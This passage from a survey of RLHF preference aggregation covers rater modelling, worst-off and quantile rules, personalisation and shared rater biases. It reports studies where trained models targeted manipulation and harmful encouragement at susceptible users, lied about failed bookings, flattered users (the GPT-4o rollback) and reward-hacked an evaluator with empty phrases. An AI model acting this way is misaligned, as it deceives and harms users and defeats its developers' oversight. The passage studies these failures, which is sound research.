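With two answers, the Borda count gives the same result as a majority vote. A third answer, written in rambling prose, can change that. Suppose the 60% prefer the list, then the clear prose, then the rambling prose. The 40% dislike lists enough to put the list last, so they prefer the clear prose, then the rambling prose, then the list. The list beats each of the others in 60% of comparisons, so its average win rate is 0.6. The clear prose beats the list 40% of the time and the rambling prose every time, so its average is 0.7. The reward model therefore ranks the clear prose first, although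 most raters prefer the list to either alternative. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) includes this among the known failures that RLHF inherits from the Borda count.

The failure arguably helps here, because the minority's low ranking of lists roughly measures how much they dislike them. But the result also depends on which other answers happen to be in the data, and lists win again if the developer removes the rambling ones.

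Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this gives raters an incentive to misreport their preferences. If the 60% pretended to like the clear prose least, its average would fall to 0.4 and the list would win. A contractor who doesn't care how the model turns out has little reason to do this, but a user with a cause might.

They also show that no method can always recover the average strength of people's preferences from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data. Their example is a college admissions chatbot whose customers mostly come from high-income families. Most customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. Students who need the grant may then miss a way to pay for college, while the majority is only spared a little reading.

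Preference learning ranks answers by their average value if raters' errors follow the same random pattern for every answer. Quirks break this condition because they affect only some answers.

### Ways to predict an individual rater

Most methods for modelling raters come from tasks such as detecting hate speech, where people label one text at a time. To use them for RLHF, a developer would have the model predict which of two answers a given rater prefers.

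*Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) gives each rater a separate output layer. BERT turns a text into 768 numbers, and each layer uses them to predict its rater's label. The loss adds up the errors on whatever labels exist, so no rater has to label every text. For a new text, the final prediction is the majority vote across all the layers. In the paper's hate speech data, about three of 18 raters had labelled each post, so most of the votes are predictions for raters who never saw it. Across seven tasks, this method did as well as or better than training on majority labels. The spread of the predicted votes also tracked real disagreement better than standard measures of a model's uncertainty did.

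*You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses one shared model and represents each rater with two embeddings, or lists of numbers. The model learns the first directly. The second is an average over the labels the rater gave to other examples, so it captures habits such as calling most things offensive. The model weights each embedding by how well it matches the text, adds it to the text's representation, and predicts that rater's label. Training maximises the probability of the labels each rater gave. The embeddings add less than 1% to the model's size.

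In preference data, the second embedding would record little more than how often someone picks the answer shown first, or calls a tie.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer choose whose judgments count by setting the makeup of a jury, for example by reserving half the seats for women. The system then draws raters who fit each seat, predicts how each would judge the text, and repeats this with many juries. The verdict is the median of the juries' average judgments. The developer can change the verdict by changing the seats, without retraining the model.

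*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with several small networks, called experts. The model combines the text with embeddings of the rater and her demographics. A gate then sends the result to two or three experts and blends their outputs into a predicted rating. Besides prediction error, the loss penalises experts that duplicate one another or go unused. The aim is for some experts to specialise in how particular groups judge, but earlier experiments had conflicting results on whether demographics add much information beyond a rater's own labels.

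*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups raters into clusters by how often they agree, then trains one model on each cluster's labels instead of one on each person's. This did better than both majority voting and modelling raters individually. Pooling labels within a cluster would dilute one person's quirk but preserve a preference the whole cluster shares. Pooling also gives each model more data, which may be why the method beat individual modelling.

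Barreto and colleagues designed their method for preference data from the start. They assume that everyone judges answers by the same features but gives them different weights:

$$r_h(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{d} w_{h,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

Here $r_h$ is the score that person $h$ would give, $\phi_k$ is the amount of feature $k$ in the answer, and $w_{h,k}$ is how much that person likes or dislikes the feature. The model learns the features and the raters' weights together, using the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss with a rater ID attached to each comparison. For someone new, the developer freezes the features and fits only that person's weights, a logistic regression that a few comparisons are enough to fit. LoRe and the earlier work on reward factorisation use the same design, developed independently.

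Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which needs no rater IDs. Instead of one score, the model gives each answer a mean score $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. When raters prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$, the loss is

$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2+\sigma(b)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If lists beat good and bad prose alike about 60% of the time, the best fit gives lists a large $\sigma$. A second version replaces the normal distribution with probabilities for a set of fixed score levels. Neither version can tell who disagrees with whom, and random mistakes can widen the spread as well as real differences in taste.

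### Familiar raters and strangers

| Method | What it learns about each rater | Labels per rater | What a new rater requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues | Her own output layer | About 2,400 or 4,800 on average | A new layer |
| Deng and colleagues | Two embeddings | 24 to 2,361 on average | Labels to learn them from |
| Xu and colleagues | An embedding, plus shared ones for her demographics | 13 to 350 on average | At least her demographics |
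| Barreto and colleagues | Weights on shared features | 10 to 30 for a new person | Only those 10 to 30 |
| Siththaranjan and colleagues | Nothing | No IDs needed | Nothing |

Deng and colleagues report gains of 4% to 17% on four datasets with more than 50 raters each. Only one of their eight datasets resembles preference data. In it, 1,059 people each made about 133 judgments of which of two texts was funnier, with ties allowed. Learning an embedding for each rater raised one model's accuracy from 54.3% to 58.2%. Part of that gain may come from learning who tends to call ties. Adding the rater's ID to the text as a word lowered accuracy to 52.1%, although Geva and colleagues had found that writers' IDs helped.

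All of Deng's test raters were also in the training data, so the gains measure how well the model learned those particular people. Xu and colleagues tested on new texts, but between 40% and 92% of their test raters, depending on the dataset, had also appeared in training. Their most encouraging result comes from the dataset with the least overlap, toxicity ratings by 17,172 people, where their model had the lowest error in every demographic group. On a dataset of safety judgments, where demographics predicted little, a fine-tuned Llama model did better than theirs.

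Barreto and colleagues ran the clearest test on new users, but the users were simulated. They defined 13 features of an answer, such as its length and number of adverbs, and created users who liked or disliked each one. After seeing ten comparisons from each of 500 new users, their model correctly predicted about 70% of those users' choices. The language models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did no better than chance when given the same ten examples in a prompt.

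The features have to come from training that distinguishes raters. When the researchers refitted the last layer of an ordinary pooled reward model to each new user, the model did about as well as with no adaptation. Pooling seems to discard the information needed to tell people apart.

They also used eight or ten existing reward models as stand-ins for groups of people, leaving one out at a time. With 50 comparisons from the one left out, their method matched or beat the pooled model in most cases. But they had removed every example on which two or fewer of the stand-ins disagreed with the majority, so this result covers contested comparisons. Their theory also predicts that when people agree, a model with separate weights needs more data to learn the same thing.

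A taste for adverbs is a quirk by the definition used here. The artificial users had only preferences of this kind, so the 70% measures how well the model learned quirks. A personal assistant needs to learn its user's quirks, but a developer who wants a policy free of them also needs a way to remove them when combining the raters. Otherwise the quirks in each rater's weights still affect the policy.

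### Turning many predictions into one reward

In the earlier example, one of the ten raters likes summaries. An almost perfect rater model would predict that, when two answers differ only in whether they have a summary, she will choose the summary 99% of the time and the others will choose it 50% of the time. If the developer averages these ten predicted votes and trains a policy on the result, summaries rise from 20% to 64% of answers. The pooled model, which had no information about individual raters, gave 65%.

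The table shows the results other rules would give, starting from 20% with $\tau$ at 0.1. The first column uses the wavering raters who disagree about lists. The second has the rater who likes summaries, and the third replaces her with one who dislikes them just as consistently.

| What the developer trains on | Lists | Summaries, one rater in ten likes them | Summaries, one rater in ten dislikes them |
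|---|---|---|---|
| Average of predicted votes | 4% | 64% | 3% |
| Average of predicted scores | Under 1% | 96% | Under 1% |
| Median of predicted scores | Over 99% | 20% | 20% |
| The worst-off rater's score | 25% | Over 99% | Under 1% |
| Each user's own score | Over 99% for those who like them, under 1% for the rest | Over 99% for her, 20% for the rest | Under 1% for her, 20% for the rest |

Averaging scores makes the quirk worse than using no rater model. A 99% preference corresponds to a score difference of 4.6 points, so her taste adds 0.46 to the average, more than twice the 0.20 it added to the pooled score. The Bradley–Terry model treats consistency as strength of feeling, and a person with a fixed habit is very consistent. The developer could cap each rater's preference at one point, which would bring summaries down to 40%. But the cap would also understate how much the minority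 dislikes lists, and lists would rise to 65%.

The median excludes any taste that fewer than half the raters hold. It completely removes both the quirk and the preference of the 40% who dislike lists. A rule that only counts raters can't distinguish a small group with a legitimate complaint from a few people with the same odd habit.

Jury learning falls between the average and the median, and its result depends heavily on jury size. Suppose one in ten of the people eligible for each seat likes summaries, and the developer applies the method to scores. About 59% of five-person juries have no such member, so the median jury gives summaries no advantage and they stay at 20% of answers. Most twelve-person juries have at least one, and the median jury then gives summaries an average advantage of 0.38, which raises them to 92% of answers.

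### The worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train the policy for whichever group it currently serves worst. They first fit a reward model for each of a fixed number of groups without being told who belongs where. The procedure assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts her choices, refits each model to its own raters, and repeats until the groups settle. The policy then maximises the lowest of the groups' average scores:

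$$\max_\pi \; \min_{u}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $r_u$ is the reward model for group $u$. After each update, the procedure checks again which group is worst off.

GPT-4 simulated the raters in this test from written descriptions of two opposed tastes. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group outnumbered the second ten to one, the model predicted 72% of the first group's choices and 42% of the second's, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

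The grouping procedure sorted all the simulated raters correctly after four rounds. The final policies were more acceptable to both groups than policies trained on a lopsided pool. In one experiment, GPT-4 judged answers by the minority's taste and rated the new method's answers above the starting model's 60% of the time. The figure was 45% for a model trained with a single reward from a pool split ten to one.

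That comparison overstates the method's advantage, because the method's own reward models were trained on equal groups. The method also scored higher than a single reward model trained on equal groups in all six comparisons, but only by 0.8 to 8 points. The tests used 50 prompts, which gives a win rate a standard error of about seven points. Most of the benefit may therefore come from balancing the data.

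In a smaller experiment, 80% of the simulated raters liked positive film reviews and 20% liked short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive reviews that were too long, while the new method produced short, positive ones. Both groups could be satisfied because a review can be both positive and short. When raters disagree over lists and prose, the worst-off rule can at best limit how often the model uses lists.

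The rule also needs a way to compare scores between raters. A rater's choices between answers show only the differences between her own scores, so they don't establish which rater is worst off. The table measures each rater's shortfall from her favourite kind of answer. By that measure, the rater who likes summaries is worst off whenever an answer lacks one, so the policy gives everybody summaries. If the developer instead gives every rater a score of zero for an answer without a summary, the rater who likes summaries is never worse off than the others and has no influence. A rater who dislikes summaries would still have a veto, because each summary would put her below zero.

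Applying the rule to groups instead of individuals removes most of this danger, because each rater then shares a reward model with the people most like her. But the more groups the developer allows, the more likely one of them is to consist of a few people with the same quirk. However many groups there are, the rule strongly protects a group's skew, whether that is a reasonable preference about how blunt replies should be or a liking for purple prose.

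### A low quantile

With distributional preference learning, the developer can train on a pessimistic score, such as the value that only 1% of the predicted distribution falls below. For a normal distribution, this 0.01 quantile is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations. The more raters disagree about an answer, the further its score falls below the mean.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on Anthropic's public preference data, where some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The hidden context is therefore the instruction a rater received, not the rater's own taste. The researchers tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

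| Reward model trained on both kinds of data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation, using the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and standard deviation, 0.01 quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed score levels, using the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed score levels, 0.01 quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Scoring by the low quantile roughly halved the ordinary model's error rate but lowered accuracy by two points. Without the quantile, the distributional models did worse than the ordinary one, so the improvement comes from the quantile's pessimism rather than from better predictions. The researchers scored existing answers and did not train a policy, and a policy optimised against the quantile might find answers whose spread the model underestimates.

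Pessimism about disagreement can also penalize answers that no rater dislikes. In the summary example, nine raters give a summary zero points and one gives it 4.6, so the mean is 0.46 and the standard deviation is 1.38. If the model recovers that spread and fits a normal distribution to it, the 0.01 quantile is −2.75, and the policy avoids such summaries because one rater loves them. Fixed score levels can represent a lopsided distribution, so they would avoid this particular mistake. But answers that are hard to judge, such as long proofs, may still lose points because their scores vary. Pessimism also doesn't lower the scores of answers that appeal to a taste all the raters share.

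### A reward for each user

The simplest way to settle the dispute over lists is to give them only to the people who like them. Barreto and colleagues argue for this kind of personalisation using the example of an answer that 51% of people prefer and 49% don't. Any single choice disappoints about half of them, while a model that adapts to each user can please everyone. In their experiments with artificial users, a personalised reward model and a pooled one each chose the best of up to 40 answers. The users preferred the personalised model's choice more often, and the gap widened as the number of answers increased.

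Personalisation keeps one user's quirk out of other people's answers, but it also removes the protection that user got from having everyone's ratings pooled. A pooled reward model would learn little from one user who approves of bad advice, because the other users would outvote her.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when a policy can tell its users apart. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model talked to the users and learned from the conversations they rated especially high or low. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as returning to drug use. Most rated good advice highly, but a few "gameable" users gave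 a thumbs-up when the chatbot encouraged the harmful act.

Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them while still giving the others proper advice. It identified them from background information in the conversation, which in the main version suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the therapist. The effect did not depend on that wording, and it showed little sign of fading when the researchers made gameable users even rarer.

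The formula for the trained policy helps explain why the rarity of gameable users offers so little protection. It sets the probability of each output separately for each prompt, and here the prompt includes information about the user. Encouragement earns the higher reward on gameable users' prompts, and the ratings of the other 98% apply to different prompts. Having few gameable users slows learning but does not change what the policy eventually learns about them. Averaging over raters reduces the influence of a particular taste only if the policy has to give all raters the same answer.

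Ordinary tests could easily miss this. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored no differently from the original model on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. A panel of held-out raters might miss it too. If 2% of people are susceptible, a random panel of 50 has a 36% chance of including none of them.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety data improved the benchmark scores but barely reduced the behaviour, even when safety data made up three quarters of the training data. Using another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better in some settings. In one setting, where the chatbot had learned to lie about failed flight bookings, filtering stopped the lying, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

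The users were simulated, and the researchers acknowledge that some of their settings are unrealistic. It is easy to believe that a small minority of users reward bad advice, but less certain how reliably a policy could recognise them from real conversations. The researchers did not train a separate reward for each user. They expect that adapting a separate model to each user would make the problem worse, which seems likely because the model would no longer have to infer which user it was serving.

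Paid raters are less exposed to this kind of targeting because the policy usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters on average. Williams and colleagues note an exception when raters hold the conversations themselves, as they did for Anthropic's early assistant (and for PRISM). Such a rater's messages may reveal her background, mood and opinions, and a policy could learn to flatter one kind of person and not another. Having someone else judge the finished conversation would leave these clues in place, but the person who gave them would no longer be the one rewarding the policy.

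A developer could personalize only part of each user's reward. Barreto and colleagues say one advantage of their design is that developers can add their own features for qualities such as safety and factual accuracy. The weights on those features could stay the same for everyone, while each user's comparisons adjust only the weights for things like lists and length. A user who rewards encouragement to take drugs then could not lower the penalty for harmful advice. She could still raise the weight on a warm, approving tone, and the policy might learn to encourage her drug use in ways the safety feature does not detect.

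## Which preferences do diverse raters share, and can a policy exploit them?

Rotating raters, broadening the pool and modelling raters all leave in place any preference that nearly everyone shares. How much this matters depends on which preferences people share and whether a policy can satisfy them without giving better answers.

### Lists, headings and length

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) looks for shared preferences in seven datasets, including PRISM, Community Alignment, Anthropic's public data, and votes from Reddit and LMArena. LMArena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, is a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. The researchers left out questions with objectively correct answers. For each dataset, they trained a small network to find how the two answers in a pair typically differ, and had a language model describe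 each difference in words. They then measured how well each difference predicts the rater's choice when the answers are equally long.

Across the datasets, raters consistently preferred answers that addressed the question directly and answers that used headings or lists instead of paragraphs. On LMArena, formatting such as headings, lists and bold text raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 points. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered it by 48 points. The preference for lists appeared among both LMArena's volunteers and Community Alignment's raters from five countries, so recruiting in more places probably won't remove it. Movva and colleagues note that earlier work, including a study by Hosking and colleagues, also found that relevance and formatting matter to raters.

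However, Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the raters in Community Alignment, which records who gave each rating, prefer paragraphs to lists. They fitted a bell curve to the raters' preferences to get this figure, rather than counting people. Raters differed more on lists versus paragraphs than on any other feature.

Raters also tend to prefer longer answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application that occasionally prompts users to compare two answers. An answer that was 2,000 tokens (very roughly 1,500 words) longer than its rival won 67% of the time and lost about 20%, with the rest presumably ties. That is an advantage of about 180 points on Scale AI's leaderboard, where only 120 points separated the first of 13 models from the last. The win rates aren't adjusted for differences in quality between models that write long answers and models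 that don't, so 180 points probably overstates the effect of length alone.

No individual could have produced this result, because users with fewer than 20 comparisons each supplied 95% of the total. About a third of the users were in Asia, a quarter in North America and a fifth in Europe, but the figures on length pool all users, so they don't show whether each region has the same preference. The users were similar in education to the paid pools described earlier, with 89% holding a college degree, and their median age was 31, so a preference they share could still be specific to young graduates.

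Users even favoured answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may take a longer wait as a sign of more careful thought, but warns that a factor missing from its model could explain the pattern.

### Changing one feature at a time

Votes like these can't show that people like length or lists for their own sake, since a longer answer may win because it contains more. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability lost 34 points, although 75% of the raters described themselves as politically centre or left. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that the answers lost because sustainability had little to do with the questions. A reward model could still learn to give such answers lower scores even where sustainability is relevant.

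In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) isolated five features by editing answers: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote an answer to add one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. People compared the two rewritten versions. Because the same model rewrote both, general effects of rewriting, such as smoother prose, should appear in both and cancel out. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority's choice counted. The raters for every feature except vagueness came from the United States and the United Kingdom, and the results are not divided by country.

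The researchers gave the same pairs to four reward models and to three commercial language models acting as judges. The models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often as the reward models did. People were split roughly evenly on flattery, while the language model judges chose the flattering version 75% to 85% of the time. The reward models differed from the human majority on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, mainly because they favored these features much more than people did.

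A policy can fill its answers with lists because people prefer them, or with jargon because the reward model mistakenly scores it highly. The two may look equally overoptimised, but new raters will approve of the lists and will object to the jargon if they are asked to rate it.

That error may have come from the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers contained jargon, the original raters chose the one with jargon 54.4% of the time, perhaps because good answers to technical questions tend to use technical terms. The preference weakened when the edits changed only the jargon. A more varied pool of raters would probably have produced the same misleading pattern, because it comes from which answers contain jargon and not from who judged them. Reward models can also learn such patterns from a small amount of biased data. *From Lists to Emojis*, a study of formatting, reports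 in its abstract that biasing less than 1% of the data was enough to create a significant bias.

The original raters' preference for lists was stronger, at 65.5%. Under the formula for the trained policy, with $\tau$ at 0.1, this preference would raise the share of answers with lists from 20% to over 99%. Hiring more raters with the same preference would not change the 65.5%.

### Confident wording

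*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) traced language models' overconfident wording to RLHF and found that annotators were biased against text that expresses uncertainty. Its experiments on how people respond to such wording included only U.S. participants. In Anthropic's data, Movva and colleagues found that answers lost 14 points if they expressed uncertainty or deflected the question. That figure combines honest doubt, which a developer might want to protect, with plain evasion.

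The best comparison across languages measures trust rather than preference. For *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 bilingual people each for French, German and Japanese. Everyone saw 30 hard trivia questions in English and 30 in the other language, each with the opening of a model's reply, such as "I think it's". They chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer.

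| Language | Reliance on strongly worded replies |
|---|---|
| English (all participants) | 66% |
| French | 55% |
| German | 62% |
| Japanese | 79% |

The French speakers responded to expressions of certainty and doubt in roughly the same way in both their languages, so their low rate probably reflects the people who took part more than the French language. The Japanese speakers relied more on replies in Japanese than in English whenever the reply expressed any degree of certainty, even a hedge such as "I think". A policy that learned to hedge from English-speaking raters might therefore give Japanese readers less warning than intended.

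These rates suggest what a policy could gain from sounding sure when a rater can't check the facts. They don't measure what raters would vote for, since someone can trust a confident answer and still prefer a cautious one. On multiple-choice test questions, 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, as were 49% of those from a small Llama model. The policy would only need to leave out hedges, not add words like "definitely". Rathi and colleagues report that people tend to rely even more on plain answers, with no expression of certainty, than on strongly worded ones.

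On contested subjects, people seem to want less certainty. In PRISM, where participants often discussed topics such as abortion and religion, answers that asserted definite opinions instead of staying neutral lost 8 points, but answers that declined to express any opinion lost 14.

### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT. It began a full rollback three days later because the updated model was too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

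The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. ChatGPT has far more users than any pool of paid raters, they are more varied, and different people give feedback every day, so the raters were close to as diverse and as often rotated as they could be. OpenAI says that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift.

Before the release, OpenAI also tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Most of them had presumably contributed little or nothing to the training feedback, so they resembled held-out raters. These new users liked what the earlier users had rewarded, so a small transfer gap would have been no protection. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the model because of the positive results from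 users. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI also cites changes in how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, possibly by letting a model adapt its flattery to the individual, as the policies in the experiments by Williams and colleagues did with gameable users. OpenAI doesn't say how much each change contributed. The case is good evidence that many users reward agreement, but not of how strong that preference is or whether it is equally common in different countries.

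Bharadwaj's raters showed no preference for flattery, whereas ChatGPT's users apparently did. One possible reason is that the raters were judging replies to somebody else. A rater who reads "your insightful question" in a reply to a stranger has no reason to feel flattered. Movva and colleagues' data are consistent with this explanation. Reddit voters, who mostly judge replies to other people, favoured critical answers, while Community Alignment's raters, who judged their own conversations, did not. If the explanation is right, a developer could reduce the reward for flattery by having people rate conversations they weren't part of, without changing which groups the raters come from.

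Asking the same people again later might also help, because someone who enjoys hearing that an impulsive plan is brilliant may rate the conversation differently after a month. In its first post on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

### Subtracting style from a leaderboard

LMArena has the same kind of large, changing crowd, but its votes rank finished models. In 2024, its operators were puzzled that the small GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reports that the ranking changed when the operators controlled for length and formatting.

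Scale AI uses a similar method, which adds style to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma \cdot (\phi_A - \phi_B)\big)$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models. The term $\phi$ lists the style features of each answer, such as its length and number of headings, and $\gamma$ measures how much voters reward each feature. Scale AI also adjusts for which model the user was already talking to. The leaderboard then ranks models by $\beta$ alone. When Scale AI controlled for length, formatting and loading time together, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth and GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first.

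These adjustments assume that a feature such as length affects votes only through style. If longer answers are sometimes better because they explain more, controlling for length also removes some of the credit for quality. LMArena, now called Arena, later added controls for emojis and for how positive an answer sounds, because it suspected that models had become more emotionally expressive. It acknowledges that this analysis is observational and that positive answers may also tend to be better.

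In the same month as the GPT-4o update, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, on LMArena. It ranked near the top, but Meta released a different version for download. The episode suggests that a developer can tailor a model to a large anonymous crowd. The ranking alone can't show which of the model's habits won the votes, or whether voters were wrong to like them.

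### Where the crowds disagree

Several preferences that look strong in one dataset are reversed in another. These are some of the conflicts that Movva and colleagues found:

| Trait | Wins votes in | Loses votes in |
|---|---|---|
| Informal tone | LMArena, Reddit | PRISM |
| Flippant jokes | LMArena, Reddit | Anthropic's data |
| Critical stance | Reddit | Community Alignment |
| Refusing a harmful request | Anthropic's data | LMArena |

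The datasets also differ in their questions, instructions and candidate answers, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of who the raters are. Within Community Alignment, though, some preferences varied with raters' country, gender or politics. Preferences also varied with personal attitudes in *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (2025), a study of more than 7,500 conversations from a multicultural dataset. Users who thought AI should reflect their own values gave higher scores to answers that showed curiosity, and lower scores to answers with reasoning and nuance, than users who cared less about this.

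For the same reason, it is doubtful that raters share a preference about tone. *HumT DumT* (2025) found that people generally preferred answers that sounded slightly less human, but preferred greetings that sounded more human. A developer could easily mistake a preference that depends on the topic for one that depends on the rater, or the reverse.

The conflict over refusals has the clearest consequences for training. On LMArena, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 points, and the winning answer often contained toxic material. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on these votes, and it chose the safe answer 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. After they reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs that most strongly showed the preference against refusals, that rose to 46.2%, and the model's other abilities didn't suffer.

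Reversing votes makes sense only if the voters' job is to extend the designers' judgment. A developer could also have hired different raters, since Anthropic's crowdworkers preferred refusals to harmful compliance. Broadening the rater pool helps with a preference like the one for harmful compliance because some groups don't share it, but no pool in the comparison had the opposite preference about lists.

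### Several judges with the same weakness

Researchers have studied combinations of model judges more thoroughly than combinations of human judges. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with five small reward models instead of one. The five models learned from the same labels and differed only in their random seeds. To imitate disagreement among people, the researchers made 25% of the labels wrong.

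They tried three ways of combining the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$. One was a plain average. Another used the lowest of the scores. The last subtracted a penalty for disagreement:

$$R = \bar R - \lambda \, \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} (R_i - \bar R)^2$$

where $\bar R$ is the average score and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. When the policy's answer was the best of up to 12,500 candidates, all three did better than a single reward model. With the wrong labels included, however, the plain average still led to overoptimisation, while the two cautious rules didn't. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed 0.2, which held back its improvement.

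The cautious rules work because the five models make different mistakes. If all five add two points for a confident tone, the lowest score includes those two points and the disagreement penalty does not offset them. As in the original experiment, a "gold" model supplied the labels, so an error of this kind would also have gone unnoticed if the gold model shared it.

A mathematics experiment avoids this problem because the right answers are known. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems. They asked an evaluator model "Is the answer correct?" and used the log-probability it gave to "Yes" as the reward, instead of checking the answers. With the model as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. When training continued much longer, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed.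 The model had learned to repeat its final answer and add empty phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

The researchers then averaged the rewards from the model itself and one frozen model from each of three other families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy collapsed again late in training while the reward kept rising. The model had found patterns of empty reasoning that most of the four evaluators accepted.

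Averaging the logarithms of the evaluators' probabilities is a stricter test than averaging the probabilities themselves. If three evaluators put the chance of "Yes" at 99% and the fourth puts it at 1%, the average probability is about 75%, but averaging the logarithms gives the equivalent of 31%. One firm objection therefore lowers the reward sharply, yet the model still kept increasing its reward.

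Rentschler and Roberts compare this to polling people, which reduces noise but can't remove a systematic bias. The comparison holds for the arithmetic, but people are probably harder to fool this way. Three of the four evaluators never changed, so a phrase that worked once would keep working, whereas readers get tired of a trick, as some may have with "delve". One of those three had already proved exploitable on its own, and the fourth evaluator was the model being trained.

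Known answers worked better than extra evaluators. Accuracy remained stable when the researchers showed the evaluator the correct answer on 10% of the problems, and declined only slightly when they did so on 1%. Developers could try the same with human raters by having experts check the facts in a small share of comparisons and showing raters the results. That might reduce the reward a model gets for confident errors, but questions of style, such as whether a reply should use bullet points, have no correct answer to show.

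### What makes raters more alike

Some shared preferences come from how the rating job is set up. Bharadwaj's participants, for example, were told to "pay close attention to the content and formatting of the responses", which may have strengthened the preference for lists that the study was trying to measure. They had also all passed the same qualification test for AI tasks. Recruiting from more countries would not have changed the instructions or the test.

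Time pressure, which pushes raters to judge an answer by its appearance, could have a similar effect. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical errors. Asking for separate ratings of accuracy and other qualities improved language models' judgments but made no significant difference to crowdworkers' judgments. Perhaps the crowdworkers weren't checking the facts in either case. Giving some of them more time or a reference text would show whether they could have done better.

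Raters who use chatbots to do their work could make a pool even more uniform. There seem to be no current measurements of how common this is. Suppose human raters are evenly split on flattery, as Bharadwaj's were, but a fifth of the ratings secretly come from chatbots that choose the flattering answer 80% of the time. Flattering answers then win 56% of comparisons. With $\tau$ at 0.1, the policy's share of flattering answers rises from 20% to 74%, even though the people in the pool don't prefer them on average.

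Replacing raters wouldn't help if the new ones used the same chatbots to rate. Using different chatbots might not help much either, because Kohli found that nine language models provided only about as much information as two independent judges. The ratings would look to a developer like agreement between people in different countries.

### Is a shared preference part of quality?

A preference that most raters share may be a sound one. A list is often easier to scan than a paragraph, and if nearly everyone prefers lists, a developer who trains that preference away is making the product worse. Bharadwaj and colleagues saw a mild version of this when they retrained their reward models on examples in which an answer with an added feature always lost to a better one. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, mostly because the models stopped favouring vagueness and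 jargon. But their disagreement about lists rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because people wanted lists.

Controlled edits can answer part of the question. If people prefer the edited answer when its content is the same, they are responding to the surface feature. If they no longer prefer the feature, as with jargon, its earlier success probably came from something else in the answers. The edit must leave the content unchanged, though, which is difficult. One of Bharadwaj's sample edits for length expands a sentence about the benefits of exercise by adding jogging, cycling, 30 minutes a day and the stress hormone cortisol. Someone who prefers the longer version may want the extra information rather than the length. A separate group of people should check that both versions make the same claims before voting begins.

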